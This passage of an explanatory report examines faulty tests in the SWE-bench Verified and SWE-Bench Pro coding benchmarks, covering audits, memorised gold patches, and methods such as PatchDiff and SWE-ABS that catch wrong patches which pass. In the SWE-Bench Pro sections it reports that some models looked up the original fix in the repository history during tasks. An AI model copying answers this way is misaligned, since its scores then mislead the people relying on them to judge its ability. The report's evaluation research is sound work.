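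GPT-5.2's patch may have been good. Wu and colleagues advise treating a model's earlier exposure to a benchmark separately from whether its patches work beyond the tests they passed, because each requires its own evidence. Django-14725 distorts the comparison between systems, because a model that remembers the parameter's name passes while one that solves the problem equally well under another name fails. The score then rewards memory, most of all on the tasks with the strictest tests, where a correct solution is not enough to pass.

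OpenAI then tested how much other models remembered by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task in Verified. GPT-5 had the issue, the gold patch and the tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out details. Another model rated how much each answer revealed. Where the answers revealed a lot, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much in its questions.

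All three models could reproduce either the gold patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Given only the identifier django-11099, Gemini reproduced details of the issue and its fix, a corrected pattern for checking usernames. Claude quoted a comment from astropy-13236 word for word. Given a fragment of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for django-11451. The title mentions skipping a database query only when the username is missing, but the gold patch also skips it when the password is missing, and GPT-5.2's answer included both conditions.

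These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered, and a model that produces a patch under persistent questioning may not reproduce it while fixing a bug. The reasoning in django-14725 is better evidence, because the model used what it remembered during the task. But it is one case out of 31. GPT-5.2 may have guessed or inferred the missing details in some of the others, and the reviewers may have been wrong to call some of them nearly impossible.

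### Scores above 83.6%

If no system could pass the 82 faulty tasks without knowing the original fix, a system without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%, by solving all of the other 418. The best score just before the audit was 80.9%, a little below this limit. But GPT-5.2's success on the 31 tasks shows that models can pass some faulty tasks, so the 80.9% score does not establish that models had solved nearly all the fair ones.

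Scores have since risen far above the limit. In the 1 September version of Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard* (2026), Claude Opus 5 has 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. The eighth model on the list has 93.4%. Claude Opus 5's score means it passed 485 tasks. Only 418 tasks are outside the faulty group, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 inside it.

The lower estimates of the error rate lead to the same puzzle. If only 5% of the tasks, or 25, are faulty, Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least ten of the faulty ones, because it failed only 15 tasks in total.

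So most of the faulty tasks were not impossible for these models. One possible reason is that newer models remember more of the fixes. They may also have become better at using the naming habits and error messages in the surrounding code to predict what a project's developers would do, which is a real skill even if the issue did not require it. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too pessimistic, although their description of the tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible" allowed for some being solvable. The scores alone are not enough to determine how much each of these contributed, or whether the tests are fair, since a model that has learned what the tests expect can pass even an unfair test.

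The leading models' scores are now so close that a few faulty tasks can decide their order. Claude Opus 5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.6 points, or three tasks. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish the hidden requirements its tests assume and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. In 2024 or 2025, a second score on the 418 other tasks could have shown how much the faulty ones distorted the comparison, but it would reveal little about today's best models. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in total, so it solved at least 96.4% of those 418.

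## Audits of SWE-Bench Pro, where missing requirements were written in

OpenAI dealt with unfair tasks in SWE-bench by discarding them, which removed two thirds of the tasks it screened. SWE-Bench Pro instead kept the tests from the original fix and added the missing information to the task description. For example, the unchanged test for pylint-4551 would be fair if the description gave the name `get_annotation`.

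SWE-Bench Pro needed added requirements more than SWE-bench did. Its average gold patch changes 107 lines in four files, Deng and colleagues report, compared with 12 lines in one file for typical earlier benchmarks. Many of its tasks add new features, and the tests for a new feature often call functions that don't exist in the old code.

### What the writers added

Each task description in Pro has up to three parts. The first is a problem statement, which human writers wrote from the commit message, the issue and the pull request. Sometimes they had little to work from. Deng and colleagues show a commit whose only explanation was "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)" (vCard is a file format for address-book entries). The writer expanded this line into a full bug report, with steps to reproduce the failure and a statement that the importer should ignore any properties it doesn't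 recognise.

The second part is a list of requirements, which the writers based on the gold patch and the tests. If a test checks for an exact error message in a log, the list must quote that message. The requirements are supposed to describe behaviour without giving code. The third part, which only some tasks need, lists the public functions and classes that the gold patch created or changed, with their file locations, inputs and outputs.

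One task comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalogue of books. The problem statement is a request to use Google Books as a fallback when Amazon has no data on a book. Under the requirements, the list `STAGED_SOURCES` must include `google_books`, and the function `stage_from_google_books` must fetch and store the data. If Google returns more than one match, the program must log a warning and store nothing. The third part lists further functions, such as `fetch_google_book` and `process_google_book`, and a class, `BaseLookupWorker`, that runs lookups in the background.

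An AI with this description no longer has to guess names, but it must divide the work into the same functions as the original developer and put them in the same file. The additions make the tests fairer by ruling out other designs in advance, but the tests accept no more solutions than before. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure how well a model implements a change described in detail, rather than how well it resolves ambiguity.

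Human reviewers also checked every fail-to-pass test and removed those that were irrelevant to the task description or too broad. If no tests remained, they dropped the task. Neither criterion would catch a test that checks too little, and removing tests can only reduce the suite's coverage. OpenAI's 2024 screening of SWE-bench had the same gap.

Deng and colleagues still list the dependence on the original tests as a limitation, because those tests may reject correct solutions. They write that a benchmark would ideally have verifiers that recognise any valid solution.

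### Scores with and without the additions

To see how much the additions mattered, Deng and colleagues ran two models with the full description and again with the problem statement alone.

| Model | Full description | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

They attribute the drop to false rejections. Without the lists, models choose their own names and designs, but the tests require particular ones. If false rejections accounted for the whole drop, the tests would be rejecting about two thirds of the correct patches GPT-5 wrote from the problem statement alone.

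That is probably too high, because the additions also make the problems easier. In the Open Library task, they specify which files to change and how to handle multiple matches. Without this help, a model will write more patches that are wrong. The experiment counts how many patches pass but doesn't establish which failed patches were correct, so it can't separate the two effects. It does show that a score on Pro depends heavily on what the writers chose to include.

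### OpenAI's audit of the public tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after an audit of the 731 public tasks (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

The audit began with an automatic filter that examined the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish details that a competent engineer could infer from details that nobody could know. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five experienced software engineers assessed each task.

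| Stage | Tasks | Share of the 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 286 | 39.1% |
| Judged broken by agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Judged broken by engineers | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% of tasks broken. It sorted the faults into four types, which affect grading differently.

| Fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct patches fail because they differ in details the description leaves open |
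| Underspecified prompt | Correct patches fail because the tests check requirements that nobody could reasonably infer |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete patches pass |
| Misleading prompt | Patches that follow the description fail because the tests require something else |

The first two types are the "narrow" and "wide" tests from the February audit under new names. OpenAI now treats the second type as a fault in the prompt rather than in the tests.

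Adding detail to a task risks making the prompt misleading. OpenAI gives the example of a function that turns entries in a book's table of contents into formatted text. The description specifies the output down to individual characters, and its examples begin with one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two. An AI that copies the examples exactly will fail, while one told nothing about the spacing might have matched the tests by following the existing code.

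### How far the two reviews agreed

OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgments overlapped with 74% of the fault categories the agents had assigned. This figure measures agreement on the kind of fault, not on whether a task was broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* omits this distinction and reports that the two sides agreed in 74% of cases.

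OpenAI adds that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. If that applies to all 286 flagged tasks, it is unclear why the engineers' total is only 249. The other 37 may have had faults too mild to count, but OpenAI does not explain how severe a fault had to be.

The two reviews were also not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first view from the description, the tests and the gold patch. This may have brought their conclusions closer to the agents', but it may also have helped them find real faults they would otherwise have missed.

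The engineers' and agents' reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). The engineers also more often assigned several faults to the same task. OpenAI concluded that the agents had been conservative and had undercounted overlapping faults.

Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the reviewers' figures are minimums if they were right about the flagged tasks. If one in ten of the unflagged tasks were also broken, the share for the whole benchmark would be 33% by the agents' count and 40% by the engineers'. The filter probably missed lenient tests more often than strict ones, because it relied on how models failed, and a wrong patch that passes a lenient test leaves no failure to examine.

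Aggarwal and Hu had two AI judges check all 731 tasks, but only for overspecified tests. The judges flagged 258 tasks, or 35%, even though Aggarwal and Hu counted everything in the requirements and interface lists as specified. The same judges flagged only 23% of SWE-bench Verified, whose task descriptions nobody had expanded. The additions to Pro presumably still helped, since its larger tasks have more details to specify.

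The 35% is less certain than the figure for Verified because the judges' rate of false alarms on Pro is unknown. Aggarwal and Hu measured that rate on Verified using tasks that human annotators and nearly all leading systems had found unproblematic, but they had no such set for Pro. In the data kept for the final check, the judges also missed 10 of the 45 Pro tasks that other researchers had already repaired for overly narrow tests.

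OpenAI had a stake in the result because its own models compete on these benchmarks. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on Pro in an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. This stake is a reason for someone else to check the individual labels. However, anyone can confirm the mismatch between one space and two by comparing the description with the test.

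### A score of 80.3% with 30% of tasks broken

OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise came from a change in test conditions. The 23.3% matches Deng and colleagues' result for GPT-5 at medium effort, in runs limited to 50 steps and two dollars per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under both limits and 41.8% in their main results, which kept only the step limit.

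The 80.3% score is harder to understand if 30% of the tasks are broken, because passing every sound task and no broken ones would give only about 70%. The model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. The agents counted 200 broken tasks and 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. The engineers counted 249 broken tasks, which raises that minimum to 105.

Low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass, but this explains only part of the difference. Even if the model passed all 69 tasks in which the engineers considered low coverage the main fault, it must also have passed at least 36 of the other 180. In those 180 tasks, the engineers mainly saw faults that cause correct patches to fail.

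As on SWE-bench Verified, a model can pass such a task by inferring, guessing or remembering the original developer's choice. Some models also looked up the gold patch in the containers they worked in, which held each project's full version history. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its index in mid-June 2026 for this reason. OpenAI does not name the model that scored 80.3%, so there is no way to tell whether copying contributed to that score.

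"Broken" therefore means that the verdict on a task is unreliable. A model may still pass a broken task, so 70% is not a ceiling on the score. Subtracting the broken tasks would not correct the score either, because some of the patches that passed them may be good.

### Lenient tests and a preserved bug

Soon after OpenAI recommended Pro, an independent auditor examined 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Random sampling has an advantage over OpenAI's approach because it includes tasks that no filter would have flagged. The auditor mainly complained about lenient tests and inflated requirements.

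One of the lenient cases comes from NodeBB, a program for running online forums. The task is to let people register with an invitation token and no email address. Both registration tests still supply an email address, so neither checks the new behaviour. The auditor suspected that the developers had updated existing tests to fit a changed function but had not written any new ones. That would explain how the tests qualified for the benchmark, because a test that calls a function in its new form fails on the old code and passes with the gold patch, even if it never checks the behaviour that users asked for.

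Writing in the missing requirements had the side effect of inflating them. The writers were supposed to add what a model needs to know to pass the tests, but in many tasks they also listed details of the gold patch that no test checks. A model gets the same score whether or not it follows these details. The longer description makes the task look thoroughly specified, although the tests enforce only part of it.

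A task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has a fault that a list of requirements could not easily repair. Flipt lets its users write rules that compare a value with a list. The operator `isoneof` should return true if the value is in the list, and `isnotoneof` should return true if it is not. The developers mistakenly made `isnotoneof` behave exactly like `isoneof`, and their tests contained the same mistake. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4. The right answer is true, but the test passes only if the code returns false.

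The developers later corrected the operator, but the benchmark uses the tests from the original commit, so a model has to repeat the bug in `isnotoneof` to pass. The usual check during construction could not have exposed this, because the gold patch contains the same bug and passes. To make the task consistent, the writers would have had to list the bug as a requirement.

These examples are easy to verify, but they don't show how common each fault is. Claude did much of the analysis, and people could disagree with its judgment of whether a test covers enough of a feature, just as they could with a human reviewer's.

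### Datacurve's count of wrong verdicts

The audits described so far assessed whether a task could produce a wrong verdict. Datacurve, a startup, tried to measure how often Pro's tests actually produce one. It published its results in May 2026 alongside its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE.

According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each of the two benchmarks. It ran ten model configurations three times on each task, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem, and Datacurve compared those judgments with the test results.

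| Benchmark | Correct patch rejected | Incorrect patch accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

VentureBeat's two error figures for Pro must be shares of all the attempts Datacurve reviewed, with the tests rejecting a correct patch in 24% of attempts and accepting an incorrect one in 8.5%. Together these make 32.5%, which matches VentureBeat's report that about a third of all verdicts on Pro were wrong. Its wording suggests instead that the tests reject 24% of all correct patches and accept 8.5% of all incorrect ones, but in that case the overall error rate would lie between the two figures and could not exceed 24%.

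This makes the tests look considerably worse. Suppose 60 of 100 patches passed. The 100 patches would then divide as follows.

| | Correct patches | Incorrect patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 51.5 | 8.5 | 60 |
| Fail | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 75.5 | 24.5 | 100 |

Of every 100 patches, the tests would be rejecting 24 of the 75.5 correct ones (32%) and accepting 8.5 of the 24.5 incorrect ones (35%). Both percentages depend on the assumed pass rate. If Datacurve's judge was right, the average score on these tasks was 15.5 points too low whatever the pass rate, because the tests wrongly failed 24 patches in every 100 and wrongly passed 8.5.

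One rejected patch shows a limit of the interface lists. Pro's writers listed public functions and classes, so they could easily miss a private helper, meaning a function intended only for use inside its own part of the program. In this task, the original developer had reorganised such a helper, and the tests import a name that exists only in the developer's version. An agent solved the task by putting the same logic directly where it was needed, but failed the tests because the name was missing.

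Datacurve also found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 had looked up the original fix in the version history in more than 12% of their attempts on Pro. These attempts made up about 18% of the passes for Opus 4.7 and 25% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this, and Google's Gemini models did it in about 1% of attempts. Such a pass does not show whether the model could have solved the problem itself, even if the copied patch is correct and the tests are right to accept it. Counting these passes also favours models that search the history.

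The error rates come from only 30 randomly drawn tasks, and a different draw might have given quite different rates. A strict test tends to reject correct patches from many models, so the 900 attempts are far from independent. The 24% amounts to about 216 attempts, and as few as eight tasks could have produced all of them.

When the language model that judged the patches disagrees with the tests, it may be wrong, and VentureBeat doesn't mention any human review of the model's verdicts. Datacurve also benefits commercially if Pro looks unreliable and DeepSWE looks sound, but it published the tasks, the agents' attempts and the evaluation code, so other researchers can check the result.

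Datacurve's 8.5% is a share of verdicts, while OpenAI's 9.4% is the share of tasks in which its engineers named low coverage as the main fault. A lenient test produces a wrong verdict only when the patch is wrong. If only 9.4% of tasks had lenient tests, about nine in ten patches for those tasks would have to be wrong and still pass to make up 8.5% of all verdicts. That seems unlikely for the models Datacurve used. Either Datacurve's sample or its judge exaggerated the problem, or Pro has more lenient tests than OpenAI's engineers counted. The second explanation would fit a filter based mostly on failed attempts.

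### Repairing the tasks people had reported

In September 2026 Pujun Zheng and colleagues released SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a repaired version of the public tasks. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the team collected 119 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them. In 75 cases the tests were too narrow: they required particular strings, data types, orderings or behaviour at boundary values that the description did not specify.

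These 75 tasks confirm that the written requirements had missed many of the details they were meant to supply. The proportions are weaker evidence of which faults are most common in the benchmark, because people who run a model on Pro have a reason to investigate when a good patch fails but little reason to look again at one that passes. Public reports will therefore tend to include more strict tests than lenient ones.

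The repairs also cover only part of the problem the other audits describe. The 119 reported tasks are 16% of the public set, about half the share that OpenAI's engineers considered broken. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 57 of the 75 narrow tasks before repair, but also 201 of the 656 others. Aggarwal and Hu caution that even the repaired 75 could still contain other overspecified checks.

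## Experiments that find wrong patches among those that pass

People who run a benchmark rarely re-examine patches that passed. Four research teams have done so systematically, running further tests on patches that the hidden tests had accepted and counting the failures. These experiments can find actual wrong patches that passed, whereas expert reviewers could only judge whether a task's tests might accept one.

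Each additional test needs an expected result, which the teams mostly took from the gold patch, the original human fix. A patch that fails such a test behaves differently from the gold patch, but it is wrong only if the issue or the program's existing behaviour called for what the gold patch does.

### Running the tests the benchmark skips

The grading program runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that the project's other test files check. To find out how often this happens, Wang and colleagues took all 877 passing patches that three AI systems (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) had produced for tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

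Wang and colleagues ran every test file in the project with the AI's patch and again with the gold patch. A patch failed this check if at least one test passed with the gold patch but not with the AI's. Some tests fail at random, so the researchers reran the deciding tests 20 times with the gold patch and dropped the unreliable ones. They also ignored tests of coding style, such as one that checks for stray spaces at the ends of lines.

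Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. One of these, from CodeStory, was for django-13279, which asks Django to write session data in an older format when a certain setting is on. The patch passed the hidden tests but failed a test of the function that reads this format, apparently because the function could not read the data written by the patched code.

These 68 cases are strong evidence of false acceptance because the developers had written the tests to protect existing behaviour, not to match a particular fix. An existing test can also be too strict, but a contributor whose change breaks one normally has to repair the change or justify altering the test.

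### Tests that tell two patches apart

A project's full test suite still leaves a lot unchecked. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, a program that searches for inputs on which an AI's patch and the gold patch behave differently. It works as follows:

1. It skips any patch whose code is identical to the gold patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests and records which functions they call on the way to the changed code. From these it picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly.
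3. For each function, it shows both patches and the surrounding code to a small language model, GPT-4o mini, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. The model writes ten versions.
4. If a version doesn't separate the patches and contains tests that fail with both, the model gets two chances to repair them so that they pass with the gold patch.
5. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

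PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. The project's full test suite had already caught 45 of these.

| System | Accepted patches | Fail the full test suite | Differ from the gold patch | Resolve rate | Without patches that fail | Without patches that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 91 | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 97 | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
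| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 72 | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

The gap between systems depends on whether patches that differ from the human fix count as wrong. LearnByInteract leads OpenHands by 7.2 points on the original tests and by 6.4 after the full test suite is run. If every differing patch counts as wrong, the lead shrinks to 2.2 points.

Two patches may behave differently even if PatchDiff finds no difference between them, and a stronger model might find differences that it missed. Wang and colleagues also tried two general-purpose test generators on 133 of the patches. Neither found any differences, while PatchDiff found at least one for 56 of the patches.

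### Reading 77 patches by hand

PatchDiff exposed a clear error in CodeStory's patch for sympy-22714. The patch skips SymPy's check for imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation is off. PatchDiff's test tries to create a point with the coordinates I and 1, where I is the imaginary unit. SymPy raises an error with the gold patch but creates the point with CodeStory's patch.

The old code also rejected this point, so the test expects existing behaviour that nobody had asked to change and that the gold patch preserves. If the developers had included this test, it would have been a pass-to-pass test and CodeStory's patch would have failed.

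To find out how many of the 260 differences were errors, Wang and colleagues sampled 77. One author compared each patch with the issue, the gold patch and the test results, and consulted a second author on unclear cases. They counted a patch as correct if it did what the issue asked and introduced no errors.

| Judgment | Patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

Half of the 22 incorrect patches damaged behaviour unrelated to the issue, as in the SymPy case. Six fixed only part of the problem, three made unnecessary and harmful changes, and two contained plain coding mistakes. In two of the four correct cases, the difference came from a change in the gold patch that was unrelated to the issue. In the other two, the generated test used an input for which the program has no defined behaviour.

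Matplotlib-25311 is an uncertain case. Matplotlib users can save a figure to a file and load it later, but saving some figures failed with an error. The error was caused by a reference to the canvas, the object on which Matplotlib draws the figure. CodeStory's patch leaves out the reference when saving, so the reference is empty after loading. The gold patch looks up the canvas whenever the program needs it, so the canvas is still available after loading. Both patches stop the error, and the issue does not specify whether the canvas must be available after loading.

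Eleven of the 22 incorrect patches had already failed the full test suite. Among the other 66 patches in the sample, the authors judged 11 wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain. So when a patch passes all the project's own tests but differs from the gold patch, a reviewer usually can't tell from the issue and the code whether it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues assumed that the same share of all 260 differing patches was incorrect, which gives about 74. They added 23 patches that had failed the full test suite but for which PatchDiff had found no difference, bringing the total to 97. They concluded that about 11% of accepted patches are wrong. They put the resulting inflation of the resolve rate at 6.2 percentage points in the abstract and 6.4 in the main text. Their counts give 6.5, since 97 of the 1,500 attempts would be wrong patches that passed.

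The uncertain cases matter much more than this discrepancy. If all 51 were wrong, about 31% of accepted patches would be wrong and the inflation would be 18 points. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval around the share of clearly incorrect patches is about nine points either way.

### Weak tests and misread logs

PatchDiff generates new tests for each patch. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead generates tests for each task, so a benchmark can add them and reuse them on later systems.

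Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project. The model first chose the files where new tests belonged, then the functions and lines, and then wrote the tests. The researchers ran these tests on the original human fix and on every accepted patch they could obtain from the leaderboard. When an accepted patch and the human fix gave different results, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and agreed on whether the original tests had checked too little.

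They found such a gap in seaborn-3010, an issue that requires the plotting library seaborn to handle missing values when it fits a curve to x and y data. The original test has missing values in both columns, while an added test has them only in x. A patch from IBM's SWE-1.0 system removes missing values from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns end up with different lengths. This is wrong because the issue requires missing data in either column to work.

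Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the grading program. It reads test names and results from a text log, and misread many entries that ran over two lines. In django-13710, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test's name. The program looks up each result by name, so a wrong name can hide a failure. Fixing the fault changed the lists of graded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in Verified.

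| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted patches that fail the added tests | 170 | 92 |
| Accepted patches that fail after the log repair | 64 | 79 |
| Accepted patches that fail for either reason | 176 | 169 |
| Systems whose rank changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

The 92 patches on Verified come from 26 tasks whose original tests Yu and colleagues judged too weak. Since 584 patches had passed those tests, most patches were not found to be wrong even on these tasks. The 79 failures found after the log repair are harder to dispute, because those patches failed the developers' own tests once the program read the results properly.

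The 169 patches average fewer than four for each of the 45 systems, or about three quarters of a percentage point. Even so, Amazon's Q Developer, which had led devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%, fell into a tie with it at 53.6% after losing seven patches to devlo's three.

### Stronger tests in two stages

Boxi Yu, the lead author of *UTBoost*, then worked with another team on a more aggressive method, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They collected 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-scoring systems on Verified at the end of 2025. The tests from UTBoost rejected 105 of these patches, while the new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%.

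The first stage looks for code that the original tests never run:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes a broader set of tests.
2. It reviews these tests for details that only the gold patch supplies, such as an exact error message, and loosens them.
3. A separate program traces which nearby lines affect the changed lines or depend on them. If no test runs one of these lines, GPT-5 adds a test that does.

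Running a line is not enough if no test checks what it does. The second stage therefore produces wrong patches on purpose:

1. GPT-5 writes up to two altered versions of the gold patch that are meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests.
2. Three language models vote on whether each version really behaves differently from the gold patch.
3. If a wrong version passes the new tests, GPT-5 adds a test to catch it. If an equivalent version fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

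For example, astropy-14365 concerns a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value, in any mix of upper and lower case. GPT-5 wrote a patch that recognises "NO" and "no" but not "No". The patch passed the original tests, which contain only "NO" and "no".

The first batch of tests lowered resolve rates by 10.3 points on average, which was most of the 14.6-point drop from the complete method. In a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the average drop was 16.5 points, so Pro's tests were no stronger even though its tasks were harder.

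| System | Original score | Score with added tests | Change of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 to 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 to 1 |
| TRAE (June 2025 version) | 75.2% | 58.0% | 7 to 18 |
| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 64.2% | 8 to 2 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 61.2% | 20 to 11 |

All 30 systems changed rank, but their original scores were within 8.4 points of one another, so small differences in how many patches each system lost were enough to reorder them. Yu and colleagues also regraded 29 models that could use only a command line. Their original scores ranged from 8.0% to 74.4%, and no model moved more than three places. Weak tests therefore seem to matter much more for choosing between leading systems than for telling strong models from weak ones.

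Some of the rejected patches are plainly wrong. In sphinx-8265, the documentation generator Sphinx should print `A[1, 2]` without extra parentheses when it turns parsed Python code back into text. A patch from Sonar's agent passed the hidden tests but also removed the parentheses from `A[()]`. The result, `A[]`, is not valid Python, so the patch is wrong under any reading of the issue.

Yu and colleagues' main example, django-10973, is less clear. The issue is a request for Django to send the database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program through an environment variable, a named value that one program passes to another. Python accepts only text in environment variables, so the gold patch first converts the password to text. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text. An added test uses a number, and 25 accepted patches fail it because they leave out the conversion.

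A user who entered the password as a number would get an error from these patches. But as Yu and colleagues summarise the issue, it is only a request for a new way to pass the password and does not mention passwords that aren't text. Converting them to text is a sensible precaution, and a reviewer might well have asked for it. The 25 patches are wrong only if Django is supposed to accept a number as a password, and the added test bases that requirement on the gold patch.

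### When an added test copies the gold patch

Every test in SWE-ABS has to pass with the gold patch. If one fails, GPT-5 is instructed to adjust the test's inputs or expected outputs until it passes. So if GPT-5 and the original developer interpret the issue differently, the added tests follow the developer's interpretation and can be overspecified too.

This happened in pytest-7205. Pytest, a tool for running tests, crashed under a strict Python setting when it tried to display parameters made of raw bytes. The gold patch displays them with an existing helper function and limits the text to 42 characters. The issue does not mention a limit, and the helper's default is 240, but one of GPT-5's tests required the text to fit within 42 characters. A patch that used the helper with its default limit would fix the crash but could still fail this test.

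GPT-5 had already reviewed the added tests for dependence on the gold patch. Yu and colleagues then inspected all 500 tasks by hand and still found 53 with tests that depended on it. They rewrote or removed those checks before calculating their main results. Excluding the 53 tasks altogether lowers the number of rejected patches by 501, from 2,184 to 1,683, and the average drop from 14.6 points to 11.2.

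Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that figure is the share of tasks with a faulty added test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. The second stage isn't a good check on false rejection either, because its "equivalent" patches are alterations of the gold patch. The paper's example differs from the gold patch only in a comment, and even a test that required 42 characters would accept such a patch. A better check would use correct patches written by someone who hadn't seen the gold patch.

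SWE-ABS also reports how two of its authors sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error: 47 were logic errors, 35 were incomplete fixes and 18 were other errors, mostly mistakes with data types or boundary values. None of the categories covers a patch that is correct or that nobody can judge from the issue. Wang and colleagues had categories for both and put 55 of their 77 patches in them. The share of such patches may be much lower in SWE-ABS, because its hand inspection should have removed many arbitrary tests. But the issues may not rule out some of the rejected behaviour, so "one in five accepted patches is incorrect" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

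### An audit that overturned 134 patches

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rate on Verified. Its main purpose was to attach formal specifications, or mathematical statements of the required behaviour, to benchmark tasks. It also audited the patches of Claude Opus 4.8, which had passed the hidden tests on 425 tasks (85.0% of Verified).

For each accepted patch, an AI auditor searched for an input that would show it to be wrong. A test counted against the patch if it failed with the AI's patch and passed with the gold patch. The auditor overturned 134 of the 425 accepted patches, or 31.5%, which left 58.2% of the tasks counted as solved. Ma and colleagues describe the overturned patches as 26.8% of those that passed, but 26.8 is the fall in percentage points across all 500 tasks.

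The two conditions on a test rule out only those invented requirements that the gold patch does not meet, though Ma and colleagues argue that the conditions keep the auditor from inventing requirements. A test for the 42-character limit in pytest-7205 would satisfy both conditions, because the gold patch passes it and a patch with the default limit fails.

The main text treats any such difference as evidence of an error. An appendix describes a narrower rule that would exclude some arbitrary differences, because the audit sets aside any test of something the task does not require. However, the auditor is a language model that judges patches against a formal specification, which another AI agent wrote with the gold patch in view. The appendix also states that nobody had yet run this audit on the unassisted patches, although the tables give its results.

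PatchDiff found differences in nearly the same share of accepted patches, 29.6%, but people who read a sample of these judged only 22 of 77 clearly incorrect. If that proportion held here, about 38 of the 134 overturned patches would be clearly wrong, or 9% of those that passed. The figure could well be higher, since the auditor had a specification and was looking for violations of it. We can't determine the figure from the audit alone, because it has no equivalent of Wang and colleagues' "uncertain" label. Wu and colleagues recommend that evaluators distinguish a difference in behaviour from a judgment that the patch is wrong.

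On 242 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the audit cut the share of solved tasks from 61.2% to 17.4%, overturning more than 70% of the accepted patches. Ma and colleagues suggest that Pro's hidden tests cover a smaller part of the changed behaviour. That may be true, but the solutions are also about ten times larger than on Verified. A developer who changes nine functions makes many more choices than one who changes two, and a correct patch can differ from the gold patch at each choice. On such tasks, a large share of patches would probably differ even if few were wrong.

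### Why a lower score is not a corrected score

All four teams regraded only patches that the original tests had accepted, so any false rejections remained in the scores. Under the stricter SWE-ABS tests, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code falls from 394 solved tasks to 311, or 62.2%. The 106 tasks it had already failed still count as failures, even if some of its patches for them were correct. Its true success rate could therefore be higher than 62.2%, but it could also be lower, because wrong patches may pass the added tests too.

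These experiments measure the share of passing patches that are incorrect. Converting that into the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of incorrect patches that pass, requires knowing how many of the rejected patches were correct.

The tests' false-acceptance rate in Wang and colleagues' study depends on how many of the failed patches were correct. The three systems passed 58.5% of tasks on average, including about 6.4 points from incorrect patches, and failed the other 41.5%. If every failed patch was incorrect, 47.9% of all patches were incorrect, and the tests accepted 13% of those. If half of the failed patches were correct, only about 27% of all patches were incorrect, and the tests accepted 24% of those.

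## Experiments that find correct patches among those that fail
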